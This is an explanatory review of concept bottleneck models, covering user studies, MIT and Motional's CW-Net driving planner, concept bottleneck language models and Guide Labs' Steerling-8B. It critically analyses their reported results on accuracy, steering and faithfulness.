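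The researchers attribute the weaker email results partly to the concepts being open to interpretation. When two of them labelled the study's items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Their supplementary results suggest another explanation, that even perfect corrections would have raised accuracy on typical emails by less than a percentage point. Replacing the encoder's concept scores with the dataset's own concept labels raised the label predictor's accuracy from 92.3% to 93% for emails, compared with 81.4% to 100% for sparrows.

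The interface also limited corrections. The boxes showed yes or no, but the model used graded scores from −1 to 1, so the same pattern of boxes could lead to different labels. Participants were told about this but could not see the scores. Suppose the model gives "striped chest" a score of 0.1, which appears as a blue box. A person who can plainly see stripes would want to raise the score to 1, as simulated corrections can, but the only available click sets it to −1.

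### Confidence and trust

On sparrows, people who could change concepts were more confident in their answers than unaided people, with a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. On emails, confidence did not differ between groups.

Overall trust in the model was similar in all the supported groups. But people who had changed at least one concept agreed less with one of the eight statements in the trust questionnaire, that the system can outperform a novice. Their median rating on sparrows was 4 out of 7, compared with 5 in the label-only group. The statement was true, since the model was right on 80% of the items, while unaided people were right on 73% of the sparrows and 76% of the emails. Seeing the model's mistakes about individual concepts may have led people to underrate its answers.

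An exploratory analysis is consistent with this. Among people who saw fixed concepts, each additional concept error was associated with lower odds of following a correct label, though this trend was not significant by itself. It did differ significantly from the trend among people who could change the concepts, for whom errors made little difference. People may be less put off by a wrong concept when they can correct it.

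The researchers conclude that bottleneck models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people interact with them. These conditions are sensible, but two studies can't establish each one separately. The sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and had clearer concepts, and corrections could also improve its label predictions far more. Any of these differences could explain why interaction helped there.

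### How many concepts a person can check

Both models had only six concepts because earlier work had found that people struggle with long lists. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of scenes. One group marked which of 8 concepts were present in each photograph, and other groups did the same with 16 or 32 concepts. A program added up the weights of the marked concepts to score four possible classes, and participants then guessed which class the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

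| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people found | Accuracy at predicting the model's answer | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The third column gives the accuracy of the highest-scoring class, given the concepts people had marked. Concepts had little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. Individual results had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so a gap of four or five points means little.

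Participants then chose how many concepts they would want in an explanation, knowing that longer explanations matched the model's answers more often. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64, the longest option. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32, based mainly on these stated preferences. Nobody had to mark more than 32 concepts, so the experiment couldn't have found a point at which people stop coping. The largest drop in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts.

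Most concept layers are much larger than the proposed limit. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking all 112 bird concepts would take almost three minutes per photograph, and checking the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model would take about an hour and 50 minutes. A reader who wants to understand one class score in the label-free model needs to check only the 25 to 35 concepts with nonzero weights for that class, which is close to the limit. Comparing two classes could double that number.

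Showing only the top few concepts would shorten the list but, as with the label-free model described earlier, could leave out some that changed the answer. People might still not check a short list thoroughly. In this study, they had only eight concepts to look for and missed more than a quarter of those present.

### A planner that displays its concepts

Drivers have even less time to read a list. In September 2026, researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional described the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature*. It displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car is moving. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues).

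CW-Net starts from a trained planner, the network that decides where the car should go. The researchers freeze it and insert a concept layer in the middle, so that the last stage, which scores possible paths for the car, must use the concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained the new layer on 130 million labelled driving scenes and trained the whole system to imitate the original planner's decisions. Like a post-hoc bottleneck, CW-Net has to reproduce existing behaviour, including the planner's mistakes, whereas a bottleneck trained from scratch learns its own way of doing the task. CW-Net's concepts explain the rebuilt planner, and they explain the original only as far as the imitation is accurate. Motional's Momchil Tomov, a senior author of the paper, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that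 its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

The researchers tested whether the display helped people predict what the car would do. On a private track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

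The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The driver became more cautious after seeing that the "close to cyclist" score was low. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, later analysis showed that the planner had chosen unsafe paths and a backup braking system had stopped the car. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but this experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists.

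These cases are vivid, but there are very few of them. The published paper also includes two online studies, one with 39 people, nine of them Motional experts, and one with 99, according to The Rundown. In the larger study, people who saw concepts predicted the car's behaviour better than people who saw information about speed and steering, including in surprising situations. However, a person was driving the car when that study's public-road scenes were recorded, so the study is a less direct test of whether people can anticipate the planner. Neither study measured crashes. The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner, and note that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

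### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is useful if people do better with it, and faithful if it describes what determined the model's output. User studies measure usefulness but can't establish faithfulness, because people can benefit from concepts that had no part in the model's decision.

In the sparrow study, participants in the two concept groups first read a list of six features, with pictures of where to look and a note of which species each feature indicated. The other groups saw only three example photographs of each species. The list was in effect a short field guide, and it might have improved the concept groups' accuracy even if the boxes had been blank. A fifth group with the field guide and the model's label, but no boxes, would have shown how much the boxes added. A sixth could have seen boxes from a separate detector that had no influence on the label. If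 that group had done as well as the concept groups, the benefit would have come from accurate information about the bird rather than from the model's reasoning.

Faithful concepts can also fail to help people. The email model computed its labels only from its six concept scores, yet people who saw the concepts were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the label.

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. That describes the main design, but in the first of the three road events in the 2024 version of the paper, Kenny and colleagues used a variant that computed the concepts in parallel with the decision, and the decision did not depend on them. Any help the driver got from that display therefore came from a probe, which has the weakness that Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

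Even the main design guarantees only that the car acts on the concept scores, not that each score measures the concept it is named after. In the 2024 version, concept predictions had an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 0.31, while the stage that ranks the car's possible paths was 94–95% accurate. Label-free models show a similar gap. A high "approaching stopped vehicle" score may make the car brake even if something other than a stopped vehicle raised the score. A low cyclist score might mean only that the concept layer missed information the planner had, which is why the follow-up analysis was needed.

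The difference between the two properties is easiest to see in surprising events. On an ordinary road, a separate camera system that recognised stopped vehicles would help a passenger predict braking as well as the planner's own concepts would. At the traffic cone, the camera system would have shown an empty road, so the passenger would have had no warning of the next stop.

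## Concept bottlenecks in language models

CW-Net ranks a limited number of paths for a car, whereas a language model that writes text chooses each word from tens of thousands of possibilities. If the language model's only concepts were four news topics (world, sport, business and technology), a strict bottleneck would compute the probability of every next word from the topic scores alone. As long as the topic stayed at "sport", those probabilities would stay the same, so the model would be as likely to write "the" right after another "the" as anywhere else.

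Adding more concepts would help, but not enough. Picking one of four topics takes two bits of information. One of the systems below has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens (words or pieces of words), and picking one can take up to 16.6 bits. Most words are easier to guess than that, but the choice still depends on grammar, spelling, names and everything the text has already mentioned, and nobody could list all of this as concepts. The two text-writing systems described here therefore also let information reach the output without passing through named concepts. As with hybrid image models, the risk is that the output will depend mostly on this unnamed information.

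### Sorting text into classes

Classification avoids the problem, because a few hundred concepts can be enough to tell a handful of classes apart. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted the label-free method from images to text. They asked ChatGPT for concepts that go with each class and got 208 to 476 per dataset. They then scored every text against every concept with a sentence-embedding model, a network that gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the dot product of the text's vector and the concept's vector.

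Scoring the largest datasets this way took only about 1.6 hours. For DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, asking a language model about each pair of entry and concept would have taken 267 million questions.

The scores contain mistakes, so the method corrects them before training. It sets a score to zero unless the score is positive and ChatGPT wrote the concept for the text's own class. A concept layer on top of a pretrained language model then learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

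With the correction, accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four datasets and slightly higher on two. Without it, the bottleneck model was about one to five points less accurate than the ordinary one. But the correction builds the class into the concept labels. A story about a football club's finances that is classed as "business" gets a zero for every sports concept, even if much of it is about football. To reproduce these labels on new text, the concept layer has to predict the class first, much as image models do with CUB's class-level labels.

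Sun and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate how well each concept matched the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for another approach in which a language model does the labelling. That approach had only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset because of its cost, so part of the gap may reflect the amount of data.

One demonstration deleted the concept "overpriced" from a model that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The model then changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices, so the deletion mostly affected the intended reviews. It is less clear what activated the concept in the other 21%.

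### Keeping topics out of the unnamed layer

For text generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama3-8B, an open language model, and placed two layers side by side near its output. One layer has a unit for each concept, while the units in the other, called the unsupervised layer, have no names. A final linear layer takes both layers' outputs and computes a score for every token. The concepts were the datasets' own classes, so each model had between two and 14.

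Trained on text alone, the unsupervised layer could learn the topic as well. To prevent this, a small linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer, while that layer trains to make the classifier's answers uninformative. The full loss is

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W).

L_c penalizes wrong concepts, and L_t penalizes wrong next tokens. L_d trains the small classifier to find the concept. L_e is the sum of p log p over the classifier's probabilities, which is lowest when they are all equal. With four topics, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give L_e = −0.17, and four probabilities of 0.25 give −1.39. The last term keeps the weights from concepts to tokens sparse. The small classifier is no longer needed after training.

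To test steering, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens with no prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. The table gives the share of texts that matched. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| | SST2 (films) | Yelp (reviews) | AGNews | DBpedia |
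|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept detection, bottleneck | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, ordinary fine-tuned model | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without the adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, bottleneck | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity without the adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
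| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Detection accuracy was almost the same with and without adversarial training, but steering was much less successful without it. On DBpedia, the model trained without it detected concepts with 99% accuracy but wrote about the requested topic only 21% of the time. A concept unit can therefore detect its concept accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes. Sun and colleagues call the weaker steering results close to random, but this understates them on the two larger concept sets, where guessing would give 25% and 7%.

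They also consider the differences in perplexity unimportant, because badly broken text reaches about 500. That may be right for DBpedia, but on Yelp the bottleneck model's perplexity is about twice the ordinary model's, so the bottleneck probably makes the text somewhat less fluent there.

A chatbot built with the same design has four concept units. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and steering succeeded 91% of the time. The detection units are separate from those that control the reply, so they still need to be connected, for example by a rule that turns on the benign-reply unit whenever the harmful-request unit is active.

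### Three parts of a hidden state

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report of June 2026, describes a much larger attempt, Steerling-8B, which the company released in February 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps rather than writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often covers a phrase rather than one word.

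For each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' learned vectors, each weighted by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which are created during training and have no names. The remainder, ε, is h minus k̂ and û. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position.

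The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y is also a sum of three parts:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y holds the output weights for that token. Suppose the known concepts add 1.8 to the score for "goal", all of it from "football", the unknown concepts add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.4. The total is 3.7, and switching off "football" lowers it to exactly 1.9. The remainder has to keep its old value during this change. If the program recomputed ε as h − k̂ − û, it would put back everything that the person had just removed.

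Because ε is defined as whatever k̂ and û leave out of h, the three would add up to h even if k̂ and û were random vectors. Training determines whether the split is informative, and it uses four losses. The first is the usual penalty for wrong tokens, and the second penalises wrong concepts. The third trains û to match whatever the known concepts leave over, so that little remains for ε. The fourth penalises correlation between k̂ and û.

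Training also drops the remainder, ε, at random for some positions, which discourages the model from relying on it. Removing ε altogether lowered accuracy too much. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from about 36% to 31%, even though the model kept the unknown concepts.

### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs had too much text to label by hand, so it cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had an open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tag each chunk with free-form phrases. This produced 14 million different tags. A program grouped them into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, used the language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Most of the final labels describe subject matter, but about 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic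 groups, and eight relate to alignment.

A smaller network then learned to assign these labels and applied them to about 11 billion chunks. It makes more mistakes than the original tagging. A language model rated the network's labels 2.94 on average, compared with 3.50 for the labels derived directly from the tags, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means a concept is at least minimally present.

The labels apply to whole chunks, so training has to allow for not knowing which word expresses a concept. It combines the activations over a chunk as

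1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_n),

the probability that the concept appears at least once. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. This also means that the model can satisfy the label by activating the concept at the wrong word.

Guide Labs had eight annotators rate several possible names for each of 34 concepts. The annotators saw words that were unusually common in the matching text and didn't know where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the automatic names suit the text behind them, but the study didn't test whether Steerling's activations track those concepts.

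### The developer's results on capability and scale

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens, choosing the last 150 billion to repair weaknesses. The company reports these scores for the base model, averaged over seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
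| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The company says Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average, though they used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is roughly right for the group's mean of 57.8, but Steerling trails the best model by almost 16 points. The other models are all small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the design could match a current leading model. Differences in data and training also affect the results.

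Training the same network with and without the concept module is a better test of how much the module reduces performance, and Guide Labs did this at smaller scales. The company concludes that the reduction is small and stays the same as computation increases, but the fitted curves are too uncertain to establish this. Taken literally, the curves show the models with concepts improving faster and eventually overtaking the ones without. Guide Labs attributes this at least partly to the smallest models, where the concept module takes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. The small runs also used at most 1/250 of Steerling's computation.

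More surprisingly, Guide Labs claims that interpretability improves with scale. It used four measures: the concept loss, the correlation between known and unknown parts, the share of the output that bypasses the remainder, and whether the tokens each known concept promotes match its name, as judged by a language model. All four improved as computation grew, in both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models. The fitted trends explained between half and three-quarters of the variation.

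Steerling's results were close to those predicted from the small models, though better than predicted on correlation and somewhat worse on two other measures. Its promoted tokens scored 3.77 out of 5 for matching the concept names. The fitted curve levels off at 3.92, so further scaling may improve this score only a little.

Training a single model for longer didn't always help. During Steerling's main training run, the score for matching names peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73. The known and unknown parts became much more correlated in the final third. The company blames a schedule that masked too much of the text late in training. Training on the extra 150 billion tokens partly reversed these changes.

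### How much the named concepts carry

The measure that comes closest to answering this is called concept contribution. It adds up the sizes of the three parts of a token's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and takes the share that doesn't come from the remainder:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

Steerling's average of 0.876 counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction. If the sizes of the known, unknown and remainder contributions add up to 10, the remainder accounts for 1.24. The other 8.76 could be 8 from known concepts and 0.76 from unknown ones, or the reverse. Guide Labs' reported results don't separate the two, so it is still unclear how much the named concepts contribute.

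Because concept contribution ignores signs, it also counts contributions that cancel each other out. If the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the net score comes entirely from the remainder, but concept contribution would still be 10/11, or 91%.

Reporting the three shares separately would help. A more direct test would replace the known concepts' activations with those from unrelated text and measure how much worse the predictions get, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with image models. The known concepts could matter a good deal for the subject of a text but very little for its grammar.

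### Steering Steerling

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers as the model generates text. A language model then gives the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expresses the concept and one for quality. Guide Labs averages the scores over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
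| Describing the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the extra 150 billion tokens | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but considerably reduces the quality of the output. At first, it also failed on many rarer concepts. Roughly a third never activated in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered. They attributed this to the lack of injected concepts in the model's training, and added short training phases that included them.

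### An outside test on missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use Steerling's concepts to correct mistakes. They gave Steerling 400 short clinical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had written 200 of the cases, including 132 with hazards, and Basu wrote many of the 200 himself. The other 200 were real patient messages, 12 of which contained hazards.

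For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards Steerling caught and those it missed. They then overwrote these activations with fixed values at every position. The table covers the 132 hazards in the physician-written cases.

| Change | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
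| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every change did more harm than good. The effect of setting hazard concepts to 0 was not significantly different from that of setting random concepts to 0 (p = 0.84), and the random change had the better result. Oddly, the paper's main result for "steering hazard concepts" also comes from switching them off, which one would expect to make hazards harder to detect.

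The test is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that a concept layer makes errors easy to fix. It is much weaker evidence about concept bottlenecks in general, mainly because Steerling could barely do the task even without intervention. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. If a model's answers hardly depend on whether a hazard is present, there may be no hazard judgment for a concept to correct. Basu and colleagues gave the instructions of a triage assistant to a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

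The scoring adds noise because a program counted a hazard as detected only if the response contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't count. A broader list raised Steerling's detection rate from 35% to 43% but also increased false alarms. Basu and colleagues argue that the narrow list doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But a trivial change of wording, from "the patient's provider" to "your provider", could still count as a corrected error.

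Many of the changes may be due to chance. The unsteered answers were sampled randomly, and the researchers mention switching to deterministic answers only for two methods they tested on another model. When a model samples its words, a tiny change in probabilities can change the whole answer. A second unsteered run with a different random seed would have shown how many detections appear or disappear without steering.

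The intervention also differs from the image corrections described earlier, because a statistical rule chose both the concepts and their new values, and nobody checked whether a concept such as "allergic reaction" applied to the patient. It also differs from Guide Labs' own steering, which acts on earlier layers.

According to Guide Labs, the 33,732 concepts come from general web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code. Science makes up 38% of the list and medicine 8%, or about 2,700 concepts. Basu and colleagues nevertheless describe the concepts as medical, and at one point credit them to Sun and colleagues, whose longest concept list had 476 entries. This experiment can't rule out that a specialised medical vocabulary would have done better.

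The researchers attribute the failure to the sparsity of the concept layer, where 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. Sparsity alone is weak evidence for this, because about 27 concepts per case were still above 0.01, and most of the 33,732 concepts should be irrelevant to any one patient. The average activation of the concepts chosen for steering is more informative, at 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. If these scores barely distinguish the two groups, moving them from one group's values to the other's is unlikely to help.

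On the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers had more success without named concepts. They averaged the hidden states for detected hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and shifted the model's hidden states in that direction. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of 65 detections. They appear to have computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases.

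They also report that a probe on Qwen's hidden states could distinguish hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, and conclude that the model has knowledge it fails to act on. Part of that score may come from the dataset, because physicians wrote most of the hazardous cases and most of the harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only the source of a text would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

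### Training on the signals that readers rely on

Steerling and Sun and colleagues' model are both trained directly to show signs of interpretability. The objection is that training can improve these signs without making the model more interpretable. Similarly, students rewarded for showing their working will write more of it, but some of it may have little to do with how they reached the answer.

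In Steerling's steering phases, the trainers inject the vector for "finance", and one loss rewards the model for raising its "finance" activation. After this training, the activation responds reliably to the injected vector. This is not evidence that the activation detects finance in ordinary text, because the model may have learned a shortcut from the vector to the activation.

A second loss rewards the model for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. This makes it harder to interpret how well a concept's promoted tokens match its name, the one measure that Guide Labs describes as not directly supervised. That description fits the main training run and the smaller models, but the final model was trained on something very close to this measure. Even so, the score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77.

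The methods for keeping the named and unnamed parts separate have a similar weakness, because they detect only linear relationships. If the topic could be predicted only from two unnamed units together, as with the matching scores in the earlier leakage example, the adversarial classifier and Steerling's correlation penalty could both miss the leak.

Guide Labs replies that a linear test is the right one because the output layer is also linear and the aim is to stop two parts from contributing the same thing to a token's score. This is a fair defence of the attribution arithmetic, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the unnamed part contains no information about the named concepts.

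The company's broader answer is that nothing in ordinary training makes a network use concepts people recognise, so looking for them afterwards has the weakness that Koh and colleagues saw in probes. One of its experiments supports this. While training small models, it sometimes replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones. When it did this half of the time throughout training, the score for matching names reached about 3.7. When it phased the replacement out, the score stalled near 2.6, but performance on language tasks was the same. Training can evidently make names match concepts better. The experiment also supports the objection, because task performance would not have alerted the builders that the names matched less well.

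Guide Labs accepts that its attributions can be numerically correct but misleading. In its example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender, so its contribution to each token would be correct but its name would be incomplete. The best protection is to evaluate a model with tests that were not used in its training. Sun and colleagues' steering result partly meets this standard, because a separate classifier evaluated the generated text. A natural next step for Steerling would be to apply the leakage tests developed for image models.

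### Features found after training

A builder can avoid the objection by leaving the model unchanged and looking for concepts afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder like the one Rao and colleagues used. But the features it finds may not give much control. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how much control 65,536 features gave. Their autoencoder worked on the CLIP image encoder inside the chat model LLaVA, so the features describe images, not text.

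They named each feature after the concept whose CLIP scores best matched its activations, and used the closeness of the match as the feature's interpretability score. To test steering, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, increased one feature's activation, asked what the image showed, and compared the one-word answer with the feature's name. They then divided the features into those above and below the average on each score.

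| | Steers well | Steers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear concept | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear concept | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Fewer than a fifth of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steering, though the average is an arbitrary cutoff and a different one would change the share. Among features with a clear concept, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others. Interpretability is therefore a weak predictor of whether a feature can be used to steer. Some low steering scores may be due to poor naming, since a feature that reliably makes LLaVA answer "dog" gets a low score if its name is "wolf tracks".

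Large autoencoders also miss concepts that people want. One trained on ImageNet images had a feature for 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but for only 73% of the 4,729 ImageNet concepts that VLG-CBM uses.

Kulkarni and colleagues responded by combining the two approaches. They deleted the features with the lowest combined scores, kept about 30,000, and added a small concept bottleneck for the missing concepts. CLIP supplies the labels for the new units. They also trained the bottleneck to restore the information lost with the deleted features and to produce embeddings from which it can recover the same concepts.

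| Group of features (LLaVA) | Interpretability, 0 to 1 | Steering, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Features they kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Combined model | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement in the average comes from deleting weak features, which would raise the average even if no units were added. The added units are easier to interpret than the features the researchers kept, but they steer somewhat less well, even though one of the losses used to train them was meant to make them steerable. Their advantage is that the user chooses them, so someone who needs a concept the autoencoder never found has a unit to adjust.
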